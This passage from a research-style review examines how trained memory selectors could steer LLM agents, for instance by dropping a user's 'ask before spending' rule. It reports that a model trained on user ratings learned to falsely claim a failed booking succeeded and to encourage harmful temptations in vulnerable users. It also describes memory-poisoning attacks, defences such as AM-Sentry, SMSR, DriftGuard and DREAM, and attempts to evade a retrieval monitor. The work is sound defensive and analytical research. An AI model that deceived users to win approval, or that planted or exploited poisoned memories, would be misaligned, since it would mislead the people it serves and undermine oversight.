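In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) quantify the gain, again with simulated users. They represent a user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, u and x, and measure engagement as u · x. If the item is (1, 0) and the preferences are (0, 1), engagement is 0. If the preferences later become (1, 0), engagement with the same item rises to 1, although the recommendation is no better.

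Carroll and colleagues simulated users who gradually adopted preferences that they expected to be easier to satisfy. One ranker maximised engagement at each step, and another maximised it over the whole sequence. The researchers then judged the chosen items by three sets of preferences: those the users had at each step, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations. The last set roughly approximates how tastes change without a ranker.

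| Ranker | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon ranker achieved the most engagement of the four, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original preferences. The one-step ranker moved users in the same direction, but not as far.

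The penalty gives equal weight to all three columns during training. It reduced the long-horizon ranker's engagement by 30%, a large loss for a company that earns money from engagement. The penalty also worked when Carroll and colleagues trained the ranker without access to the rules that governed the users' preferences, using a model of the users learned from 7,500 past interaction histories. Engagement was then 5.48, and the scores under the other two sets of preferences were 5.61 and 4.43.

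The simulation was designed to reward manipulation. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which let a ranker get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that not all real settings have this property.

#### User tampering

A ranker can also learn to show people material they dislike, if that makes them respond better later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this *user tampering*. In their causal diagram, a recommendation changes the user's opinions, the opinions change later clicks, and the clicks determine the reward. The ranker therefore increases its reward by changing the user, without altering the formula that calculates the reward.

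Under their definition, a ranker exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended if it had been trained the same way in a world where recommendations couldn't affect the user's preferences.

In the simulation, a ranker recommended 30 posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing a post from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. This rule simplifies an effect that some studies have found on social media.

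Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. If the ranker shows her only left-wing posts, it can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise her probability of clicking on left-wing posts to 0.75, it could expect

8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3

clicks by showing her those eight first. The number eight is invented, but the trained ranker followed this kind of plan. It worked out the user's leaning during roughly the first quarter of the sequence, mainly showed opposing posts during the second, and then served posts from the user's own side. It did the same to partisan users it hadn't met in training, and left centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, with what they already liked.

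A much cruder method received similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the sequence, then recommended only the source with the best results. Deliberate polarisation therefore added little to the ranker's reward, yet the ranker learned the same strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

### What a reordered feed does to people

Experiments with real users confirm that ranking a feed can change the people who read it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), 1,256 people used X during the 2024 US presidential campaign with a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added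 more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), a preprint, reports that participants who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than the control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in US public opinion. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be small. In a news release on the study, *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Beckwith says it is unknown whether the effects last.

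The condition with fewer hostile posts more closely resembles steering by selection, because the extension only reordered posts already in the person's feed. In the other condition, it inserted posts from other participants' feeds, which is more like adding records to a store. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

This experiment shows that ranking can change people, but not that a ranker would learn to change them. The researchers chose which posts to move, and moving them had no significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent on X. Training a ranker on those measures would not clearly have led it to make users more or less hostile.

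*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking that X itself used in 2023. The researchers randomly assigned US users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Feelings towards the parties did not change significantly, perhaps because X's algorithm changed the whole mix of posts, while Piccardi and colleagues targeted the hostile ones.

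Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and that they kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. A slanted selector could have a similarly lasting effect on an agent. If the selector's choices lead the agent to act in a certain way and save records of it, those records will remain in the memory store after a developer repairs the selector.

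### Models trained on users' approval

Unlike a feed ranker, a memory selector reaches the person who gives the rating only through the agent. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, show what an optimiser can do to an agent. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small, already safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

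In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model trained on the filtered data stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

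In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and only 2% of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging it. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from clues in the context and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language detected no difference from the original model. An agent's stored memories of its user could easily contain the same clues.

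These users were simulated, and the models are now old. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues that used human evaluators. Training on the evaluators' feedback led models to mislead them about factual and coding questions. In later tests by Shao and colleagues, agents copied highly rated past actions against users' interests, which suggests that ratings can have a similar effect through memory alone.

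### Memory selectors tuned on outcomes

Memory selectors that use measured results already exist, but their objectives are narrower than a user's approval. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describes a method called Causal Memory Intervention. For each candidate memory, the model answers the request three times: without any memory, with the candidate, and with an altered version of the candidate. An automatic scorer compares each answer with the correct one and gives the scores s_no, s_with and s_altered. The method then computes

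utility = s_with − s_no

stability = s_with − s_altered

and keeps a memory if its utility is above zero and its stability is at least zero. This happens separately for every question, so the method has no parameters to train, but it selects for a measured result in the same way that training would.

On 87 questions about long conversations, the method scored 0.846, compared with 0.839 for an ordinary embedding search. It returned about one memory per question instead of three. It never chose the harmful memories Srivastava had planted, while the embedding search retrieved them at a rate of 61%.

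The method's perfect record against harmful memories is less impressive than it looks, because it screened them out using the benchmark's labels, which marked every memory as useful, irrelevant or harmful. Measured utility differed only slightly between irrelevant memories, which averaged −0.009, and harmful ones, which averaged −0.033.

The stability rule also fails at its stated purpose of rejecting memories whose benefit is fragile, because it rejects a memory only when a slightly altered version works better. Suppose the model scores 0.2 without a memory, 0.9 with it and 0.2 with the altered version. The small alteration removes the entire benefit, yet stability is 0.7 and the memory passes.

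More importantly for an agent, the scorer needs the correct answer, which nobody has when a new request arrives. A deployed version would need a substitute, perhaps a judge model's verdict or the user's reaction. A memory would then count as useful if it improved the verdict or pleased the user.

#### Seven weights for what to remember

Chen and Cheng (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, train a scoring formula that resembles the one in Park's simulated village but has seven components:

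V(m) = w₁f₁(m) + w₂f₂(m) + … + w₇f₇(m)

For each memory, the components measure emotional intensity, relevance to the current goal, alignment with a profile of values, relevance to the user, usefulness for tasks, reliability, and how often the system has retrieved it. Training starts with every weight at 1, makes small random changes, and keeps those that improve the result, which is the share of important evidence that remains when the system keeps only 30% of a long conversation.

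With the trained weights, the system kept 77.0% of the evidence, compared with 65.7% with equal weights and 36.8% when it kept the most recent messages. The average weights were 0.64 for reliability, 0.55 for emotional intensity, 0.23 for relevance to the user and 0 for relevance to the goal (the topic of the current session). Chen and Cheng fixed the other three components, including alignment with values, at zero because they lacked the data to compute them.

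They did include that component in an artificial test. Its weight fell from 1 to 0.09 because they had deliberately given high value-alignment scores to the records the system was supposed to discard. The test doesn't show whether such records are useful in practice, but it does illustrate that training will nearly eliminate a component about values when that component doesn't improve the measure used for training.

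A side effect on the purchasing agent is easy to imagine. Suppose its user stated both "ask her before spending" and "she praised speed" herself, so each has a reliability of 1. Let the rule have an emotional intensity of 0.1 and a relevance to the user of 0.6, and let the praise have 0.8 and 0.5. With Chen and Cheng's weights, the scores are

rule: 0.64 + 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.23 × 0.6 = 0.83

praise: 0.64 + 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.5 = 1.20

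The praise ranks higher because emotional messages often contained the evidence needed to answer the training questions. The weights were set without regard to whether the agent should ask permission.

Chen and Cheng also propose using the score to decide what to delete. The first records to go are those with the highest value of

forget = (age in days)^0.7 × 1/(1 + r) × 1/(1 + βV)

where r is the number of times the system has retrieved the record and β sets how strongly the score V protects it. If two records are otherwise equal, one that the system has retrieved nine times has a tenth of the forget score of one it has never retrieved. A rule that ranks low today would therefore be more likely to disappear from the store. Their experiments didn't test this part of the design.

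Memory managers trained by reinforcement learning are less constrained. Typically, a model decides which records to add, rewrite, delete or retrieve, and the agent then attempts its task. Training makes the decisions that preceded a high score more likely. Chen and Cheng, whose own method uses seven weights that anyone can read, describe the policies of such end-to-end controllers as opaque.

### The argument, premise by premise

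The case for expecting trained selectors to steer agents goes as follows:

1. Training rewards the selector for a measured outcome.
2. That outcome depends partly on what the agent does.
3. What the agent does depends partly on which memories the selector returns.
4. Training therefore favours memories that raise the measure by changing what the agent does, whatever else they do to its expressed values.

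In symbols, training tries to maximise

J = Σ_S ρ(S | x) Σ_y p(y | x, S) r(y)

Here ρ(S | x) is the selector's probability of returning the set of memories S for request x, p is the fixed model's probability of the behaviour y, and r(y) is the measured result. Training can change only ρ. It raises the probability of sets that lead to a high r, whether they inform the agent or make it careless.

The evidence for the premises is uneven. Premise 1 is true by design for any selector trained on results. Whether premise 2 holds depends on how results are measured. It fails for Chen and Cheng's weights, because Chen and Cheng counted surviving evidence without running an agent. It holds for Causal Memory Intervention only in the limited sense that the model has to write an answer. It would hold fully for a selector trained on completed tasks or user ratings. Premise 3 has the most direct support,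 from experiments such as those by Dabas and colleagues on tool settings, although many individual memories have little effect.

If the measure captures what the user wants, training will favour memories that help her. Training can lead to harm only if the measure sometimes rewards behaviour she would object to, the selector can cause that behaviour by retrieving records in the store, and it retrieves those records often enough during training to learn that doing so is rewarded.

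### When ratings and quality disagree

Suppose the purchasing agent's selector has room for one memory and must choose between the rule about asking and the note on speed. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the agent asks before buying with a probability of 0.95 if it sees the rule and 0.05 if it sees the note. Users give a thumbs-up 60% of the time when the agent interrupts them with a question and 80% of the time when it buys at once. A month later, they have kept 90% of the items the agent asked about and 60% of the others.

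With the rule in the context, the thumbs-up rate is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.61. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Memory returned | Agent asks first | Thumbs-up | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask her before spending" | 95% | 61% | 88.5% |
| "She praised speed" | 5% | 79% | 61.5% |

A selector trained on thumbs-up will learn to return the note on speed, while one trained on items kept will learn to return the rule. A weighted average of the two measures favours the rule only if items kept count for more than 40% of it:

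0.61 + 0.275λ > 0.79 − 0.175λ, so λ > 0.40

where λ is the weight on items kept.

Even a modest difference in ratings can quickly lead the selector to return the same memory almost every time. Suppose the selector starts by returning each memory half the time, and each round of training multiplies the odds in favour of the note by e^0.18, where 0.18 is the difference between the thumbs-up rates. After 10 rounds the selector returns the note 86% of the time, and after 25 rounds 99%. Someone watching the agent would see it go from asking permission for roughly half its orders to hardly ever asking, and might conclude that it no longer cared about permission. But the model hasn't changed, and it would still ask 95% of the time if it saw the rule.

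### One-step training and simple rankers

Krueger and colleagues' simple learners behaved well when they optimised only the current round. Training a memory selector this way removes much of the incentive to sacrifice a good result now for a better one later. This doesn't help in the purchasing example, where the selector sacrifices nothing because the note on speed earns the better rating on the same order. Williams and colleagues' models also learned to deceive in conversations of one or two turns. Longer conversations of up to ten turns didn't significantly increase the harm, a result the researchers attribute to unstable training.

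Foresight matters for a slower effect, in which the selector increases its later rewards by changing what is in the memory store. Returning notes about speed leads to quick purchases, users thank the agent for them, and the agent saves the thanks as new memories. A one-step selector gets no reward for starting this cycle. But if a company tried several selectors for a month each and kept the one with the most satisfied users, it would be running an outer loop much like the one that led Krueger and colleagues' one-step learners to pursue later rewards.

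A developer could test for this with a method based on Kasirzadeh and Evans' comparison of two worlds. They could train one selector with a store that grows as the agent works, and another with a store that resets after every task. If the two chose differently from the same records, the first might have learned to benefit from shaping the store, but the developer would also have to rule out that the difference came from the selectors having seen different memories during training.

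A ranker with seven weights is too simple to carry out a plan like the polarising ranker's or to single out vulnerable users as Williams and colleagues' model did. It can still shift every user's results at once. In the example with Chen and Cheng's weights, emotional records outranked the rule for reasons unrelated to permission, and the same would happen to any plainly worded rule. Even a small selector can have a strong effect, as Kim and colleagues' retrievers did.

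A larger memory manager might learn to leave out the rule only for users who never complain. An average over all users would then hide most of the harm.

The most serious objection is that none of these studies trained a memory selector on user ratings and then measured whether the agent became less careful. Srivastava measured answers, Chen and Cheng measured surviving evidence, and the researchers behind the recommender simulations built in the incentive to manipulate. The argument shows that such an outcome is possible and easy to produce in a small example, but it is unknown how often real ratings and memory stores meet the conditions for harm.

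### A person who changes and a model that does not

The comparison with recommender systems is also imperfect, because a feed ranker changes the same people whose clicks determine its score, whereas a memory selector changes what the agent does and the user rates the result. If the agent also grades its own work, though, the selector could raise its score by choosing memories that make the agent a more lenient judge, even if the work stayed the same.

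The effects of a feed also stay with people, whereas a model with fixed parameters returns to its original state as soon as the memories leave its context. Selecting memories therefore can't give the model lasting new tastes like those Carroll and colleagues' simulated users acquired. Lasting effects have to pass through the memory store or through the user, who may get used to an agent that never asks and stop expecting it to.

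Fixed parameters make optimisation easier in one respect. Srivastava's method can give the same model the same request with and without a memory, and attribute any difference between the answers to that memory, apart from randomness. A feed ranker can't run this comparison on a person, because a reader who has seen a post can't go back to not having seen it.

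## Telling steering from legitimate learning, and defending against it

People give an agent a memory so that past experience will change its behaviour. If the purchasing agent starts asking before it orders because its user told it to last month, it has learned. Memory also changes its behaviour if it later stops asking because the selector no longer returns her instruction, but few people would call that learning. The model is the same in both cases, so inspecting it can't tell them apart.

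### Four tests

Four questions help to decide whether a change is legitimate:

- *Authorised source.* Did the memory come from someone entitled to influence this decision? The user may set her own spending rule, but a product page may not.
- *Relevance.* Does the memory bear on the task? The user's habit of skimming novels has no bearing on how thoroughly to check a product catalogue.
- *Endorsement.* Would the user, or the operator who deploys the agent, approve of the change if they saw the memory and its effect?
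- *Stability.* Would the agent do the same if it received a different fair sample of the relevant memories?

Software can check each record's source and relevance before the model acts, but those checks can't reveal a missing record. The stability test can, because it compares the selection with alternatives. However, it only shows that the behaviour depends on the selection, and endorsement determines whether that dependence is wrong.

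### Hard cases

| Case | Authorised source | Relevance | Endorsement | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user has changed her mind | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail, unless the sample excludes outdated notes |
| A privacy deletion removes a caution | Pass | Pass | Unclear | Pass |
| The harness pins a safety rule into every context | Pass | Often fail | Operator approves, user may not | Pass, if the rule stays fixed |
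| An operator tilts retrieval to offset a bias | Pass | Pass | Depends on what people are told | Fail |

Suppose the user changes her mind. The store holds five old notes in which she asks the agent to consult her and a new one that lets it buy anything under $300. The agent buys if it sees the new note and asks her otherwise. A good selector returns the new note every time, but a random pair from the six notes includes it only a third of the time. The stability test would therefore flag correct behaviour, unless the sample excluded the notes that the new one replaced.

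It is hard to identify those notes automatically. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, adopt a formula that reduces a record's weight as it ages:

w = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

Here Δτ is the time since the system last successfully retrieved the record, η sets the time scale, and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η = 60 days and κ = 2, a record keeps 78% of its weight after 30 days without use and 2% after 120 days. This decay would phase out the outdated notes, but like other recency scores, it would phase out a rarely needed rule just as quickly.

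A *privacy deletion* can remove a caution by accident. Suppose a user tells her agent to forget about her debt, and the only record of her spending rule is "ask before spending, because she is paying off a debt". The agent deletes the record and starts buying without asking. Because she was entitled to delete it, and any sample of the remaining memories would lead to the same behaviour, only the endorsement test can catch the problem, and only if someone asks her. A memory system could offer to delete the reason and keep the rule.

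A *pinned safety rule*, such as never emailing payment details, is irrelevant to most tasks, so a strict relevance filter would usually drop it, perhaps even when an unexpected instruction in a web page makes it matter. The stability test should treat such a rule as part of the standing instructions and hold it fixed while the memories vary.

The *operator's tilt* is the most difficult case. An operator might, for example, use one of Kim and colleagues' retrievers to balance a model's answers on gender. The balanced retrieval would fail the stability test by design, because a neutral sample would bring back the model's own lean. But an operator who tilted retrieval towards its own products could get the same four results. The two cases differ in whether the people affected would still approve once they knew about the tilt.

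These cases suggest a working definition: a change is objectionable steering if it depends on how the selector chose among the memories and the people entitled to decide would not approve of that dependence.

### Some sensitivity is what users want

An agent that ignored its memories would pass the stability test perfectly but be useless. Users do seem to want their assistants to remember things. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used 1,079 candidate memories for chatbots, each with a user's judgment of whether the system should store it. The users favoured storing 779 (72%). They rejected 108 because they were false, 55 for over-inference, and only 11 for overusing private information.

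In one illustration, a user asks for a restaurant that would suit a vegetarian colleague. The system records that the user is vegetarian, and weeks later it refuses to suggest a steakhouse for the user's own birthday. That memory is on topic, so a simple relevance check would let it through.

ConMem tests a memory's effects before deciding whether to store it. It generates three possible future requests, including one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where a changed detail makes it risky to apply. The model answers each request with and without the memory. Other model calls then judge which answer is better and whether the memory caused the difference. For example, a helpful effect on the relevant request scores +1, and a harmful effect on the risky one scores −1.5. If the memory has no effect on the remaining request, the average is −0.17, and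 the system doesn't store the memory.

The method kept 89% of the memories that users wanted but rejected only 39% of those they didn't. Its accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 72.2% for storing everything. It did worst on memories applied in the wrong context, rejecting only 4 of 31. These memories are the closest match to the personal habits that carried over into professional tasks in Dabas and colleagues' experiments.

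The users' answers are consistent with the stability test, because someone can want an agent to respond to what a memory contains without wanting it to respond to how the memory ranks in retrieval. Someone who tells an agent to ask before spending wants it to follow that rule every time, even when a note about speed matches the request better.

### Rules on what agents store

*AM-Sentry* is a defence that controls which memories an agent may store and then screens the ones the agent retrieves. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested it on five memory systems and four models, using 16 attack scenarios delivered by email or calendar invitation.

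It has three writing policies of increasing strictness. In the middle one, a language model rates each candidate memory from 0 to 1 on its origin (o), trustworthiness (r), type (t) and future utility (u). Ordinary code then computes

usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

and admits the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has t = 1, and a plain fact has t = 0. The user's own rule about spending has o = 1, so its vulnerability is 0 and it can enter the store. The same sentence in a stranger's email, with o = 0.2, has a vulnerability of 0.8, and the policy rejects it.

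But the formula ignores the origin of anything the model classes as a fact. If a stranger's email says that finance has approved the monitor, that claim's vulnerability is 0. A utility rating of 1 would then be enough to admit it, even with a trust rating of 0. Many of the attacks may have exploited this gap, since the policy still admitted 70% to 84% of the planted memories with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

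The strictest policy uses a seven-item checklist and a second model that looks for signs that the candidate memory has manipulated the first model. It admitted an average of 15% of planted memories with GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. Combined with the retrieval screen, it kept the attacks' overall success rate below 12% for the three stronger models and at 20% for Llama.

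Usefulness declined only slightly in tests on a simulated working week with the memory system A-Mem. Answer scores mostly stayed level or fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, although Llama also blocked many legitimate memories.

The tests may also have missed the loss of useful memories. The checklist gives a memory the worst vulnerability score if it "could change agent behavior", and a score below 0.6 means automatic rejection. Read literally, this rule would exclude "ask her before spending" and most other useful memories. The simulated week tested event recall and tool use, so losing a standing rule might not have affected the test scores. Torres and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it.

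### Records of origin

A label showing where a record came from can protect the agent long after it stores the record. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied a store shared by three agents that write reports together. The attacker uploads one document that looks like company policy and leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers they should leave out.

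The defence labels every uploaded document as external. When an agent retrieves a labelled document, the system removes any instructions about which data fields to include. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks. An earlier system, FIDES, which keeps its labels only for a session, lost them in 101 of the 110 cases.

The filter's effect on legitimate documents is less clear, since it would also remove the instructions from a genuine outside policy. The filter matches text patterns, so a reworded instruction can get past it. An agent can also summarise an external document and save the summary as its own work, without the label.

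Signatures give stronger evidence of origin. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which a server signs every record that arrives through the normal route, and the agent ignores unsigned records. This reduced the success rate of attacks that insert records directly into the database from 93–100% to zero, with 90% utility on clean queries. But a signature only proves how a record arrived. If a shared document causes an assistant to save a false memory, the server will sign it like any other.

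### Screening at retrieval

SMSR therefore has a second stage for records with valid signatures. It takes the m records most similar to the request and runs the model several times, each time with k records drawn at random from the m. A judge model classifies each answer, and the majority verdict wins. If one of 20 candidates is malicious and each run uses five, a run avoids the bad record with probability 15/20 = 0.75. Even if that record always succeeds when present, the chance that it appears in at least three of five runs is

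10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.104

Sharma measured a success rate of 8.0%, with utility on clean queries falling to 85%.

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found SMSR much weaker in its own tests, where 15% to 53% of attacks still succeeded. Its alternative does the compute-heavy reruns in advance and trains a small model on the results.

To create the training data, they stop a recorded task just before an action. A language model rewrites one retrieved memory, removing any suspected harmful instruction and keeping the benign facts. They then run the rest of the task twice, once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one. The comparison shows whether the rewrite changed the next action, prevented an attack, prevented a policy violation or made a failing task succeed. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result. They then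 train a 7-billion-parameter model to predict these four effects from information available before the action.

DriftGuard scores each retrieved memory, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites any whose score exceeds a threshold. Across three kinds of attack and three benchmarks, DriftGuard reduced attack success rates from 20–77% to 3–6%. In the worst case without a defence, the agent completed 11.5% of its tasks, compared with 56.1% with DriftGuard. DriftGuard added 1.5 seconds per task, while SMSR added 17 seconds.

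Those gains come from poisoned tasks, so they don't show how the rewriting affects an agent that nobody is attacking. Too much rewriting is clearly harmful, since task success collapsed when Pan and colleagues set the threshold so low that DriftGuard rewrote nearly every memory. The main experiments also used fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the defence.

DriftGuard also relies on the rewriting model to judge legitimacy during training. Any task-relevant change in the next action counts as drift, whether or not it does harm. If the rewriting model mistook the user's spending rule for a harmful instruction and removed it, the agent would stop asking, and the training data would label the rule as dangerous.

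### Keeping standing rules outside retrieval

If a rule should always apply, the harness can load it every time, as Claude Code does with CLAUDE.md, or enforce it with a hook, instead of relying on the selector to retrieve it. For the purchasing agent, the hook could reject any order the user hasn't confirmed, whichever memories the selector returned.

This defence addresses a skewed selector more directly than the others, but it covers only rules that someone has recognised and written down. A preference such as "she likes thorough research" is hard to turn into a hook. Protected files also need strict limits on who can write to them, because models often followed the harmful instructions that Gadgil and colleagues placed there.

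Moving general rules out of the store also keeps a monitor like the one Ahad and colleagues built from flagging them. Their monitor flags any document retrieved for several dissimilar queries, because their attack relies on reaching all three agents. A genuine rule that applies to many kinds of task would be flagged for the same reason. They tried to evade the monitor with 25 variants of the malicious documents. In 11 cases, narrowing the document's scope hid it from the monitor but also stopped the attack, and no variant stayed both hidden and effective. These attempts targeted only the monitor, not the labels. An attacker could probably still evade the monitor with several narrow documents, one for each agent.

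### Tracing a decision by removing a memory

When an agent misbehaves, its logs may not show whether the model or a memory is responsible. Ahad and colleagues applied three existing diagnostic methods to 64 failures that their planted documents had caused. One method attributed every failure to the model, another attributed half of them to the model, and the third was always inconclusive. A company that relied on the first method would retrain the model and leave the document in place.

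They argue that no audit of the model can separate a poisoned store from a misaligned model with a clean one. This is convincing for logs, which could look identical in the two cases. But running the same model without the suspect document can separate them, and their own tracing method does this:

1. Repeat the task to confirm that the harm occurs in most runs.
2. Remove the most frequently retrieved record from the store and repeat the task.
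3. If the harm stops, name that record as the cause. If it continues, restore the record and try the next one.

The method found the planted document in 21 of the 24 cases in which the harm recurred, and it flagged no records in 14 harmless scenarios. In the three cases it missed, GPT-OSS-20B kept producing patient identifiers after the document was gone, apparently because it had picked up clinical vocabulary from other stored outputs. The researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat the tracing.

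Tracing doesn't make the agent less useful, but it takes many reruns. Removing each of 300 records in turn, with five runs for each, takes 1,500 runs. This search can still miss the cause if either of two notes is enough to make the agent buy, because removing one leaves the other in place. Testing every pair would take far more runs.

### Repairing the store afterwards

Deleting a bad record may leave copies and summaries of it behind. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead presents *DREAM*, a method that tries to weaken harmful records throughout the store without knowing in advance which they are. It draws on neuroscience research suggesting that weakly reactivating an unwanted memory can help it fade.

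DREAM adds a little random noise to every record's embedding. It then scores how similar the noisy version is to the original and how far it stands out from the store's average. It treats records with unusually low scores as suspect and lowers their weight in the ranking over repeated passes. The method assumes that only a small fraction of records are malicious.

In tests on a GPT-5.4 mini agent that answers questions about hospital records, DREAM cut the AgentPoison attack's success rate from 100% to 2.1% and raised accuracy from 70.8% to 85.0%. It also took less time and fewer tokens than the four other defences tested. With a different retriever and general-knowledge questions, however, accuracy was only 36.5%, slightly better than with no defence but worse than with any of the alternatives. Liu and colleagues discuss an attacker who designs records to withstand the noise, but did not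 test one.

The method may also weaken a rule that the agent seldom needs. Each pass that lowers a record's weight multiplies it by exp(−λ), where

λ = λ₀(1 + ks)(1 − c)

Here s is the level of suspicion, c is the record's history of contributing to successful tasks, and λ₀ and k are constants. As written, the procedure lowers the weight of any record with a c of 0.5 or less, even if it passes the noise test. With λ₀ = 0.4 and both s and c at zero, ten passes leave exp(−4), or about 2%, of the original weight. Harmless records kept nearly all their weight in the paper's runs, so the danger may be limited to records with little history of use. A spending rule could easily have little history if the agent mostly uses the store for other work.

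### When every record is genuine

Researchers designed most of these defences to find bad records. But the selector could return only notes that favour speed even when every record is true and properly authorised.

| Defence | Effect when only the selection is skewed |
|---|---|
| AM-Sentry | It can drop a retrieved memory but can't add the missing rule. |
| Labels and signatures | Every record passes. |
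| SMSR's random samples | All the samples come from a shortlist that may already lack the rule. |
| DriftGuard | It scores only the retrieved memories, one at a time. |
| Pinned rules and hooks | They still work, for the rules they cover. |
| Tracing by removal | It may blame a genuine note. |
| DREAM | It has no malicious record to find, and may push the rule further down the ranking. |

Tracing could make matters worse. In the earlier example with six memories, the worst pair had weights of −1.5 and −2 and left the agent with a 0.18 probability of asking. If a developer removes the −2 memory from the store, the skewed selector returns the next-worst pair, and the probability rises to 0.50. The developer might conclude that the removed memory was the cause and delete it permanently, which would lose a true memory and leave the selector as skewed as before.

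Some defences also create a new way to steer the agent. AM-Sentry's screen and DREAM's weights help decide which memories reach the model, so they are part of the selector. Anyone who can adjust their scores can influence the agent without changing any stored memories.

### A way to run the stability test

The following procedure is a suggestion, not a published or tested method. It extends SMSR's random sampling beyond the selector's own shortlist:

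1. Pick an important action, such as placing an order, and recreate the moment before it with the real tools disconnected.
2. Build a pool of records that bear on the request and are still in force, without using the selector under test. Keep the request and any pinned rules fixed.
3. Draw many random sets of k records from the pool, run the model with each, and measure how often it asks first.
4. Run the model repeatedly with the selector's own choice and compare the two rates.

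In the six-memory example, the agent asks 70% of the time on average across the 15 possible pairs of memories, but only 18% of the time with the selector's pair, a gap of 52 percentage points. A random draw would produce that pair 1 time in 15, so a single result like this could be chance. The probability of randomly drawing the worst of 15 pairs on three unrelated requests is (1/15)³, or 1 in 3,375.

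Removing selected records can't identify what the selector left out, so the developer could then look for the missing record by swapping omitted ones into the selected set. Suppose the record with a weight of +1 is the rule about asking. Replacing the −2 record with it raises the probability of asking from 0.18 to 0.82.

A gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove steering, because a selector that simply picks the most useful records should also differ somewhat from a random draw. The developer could compare the selector's choices with those of several ordinary methods, such as keyword search and newest-first, to see whether they are unusual. The developer would still have to ask whether the user or operator had approved the difference, as with a disclosed tilt.

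The test is also too slow to run on every request. Twenty runs for each of 15 pairs would mean 300 runs for one decision, so the test would suit occasional audits of high-stakes actions.

Finally, the test doesn't check whether the store itself is skewed. If a skewed selector has already filled the store with thanks for quick purchases, a fair sample will favour speed too. An auditor could repeat the test with a copy of the store from before the selector was installed. If the agent asks far more often with the older records, the selector may have skewed the store as well.
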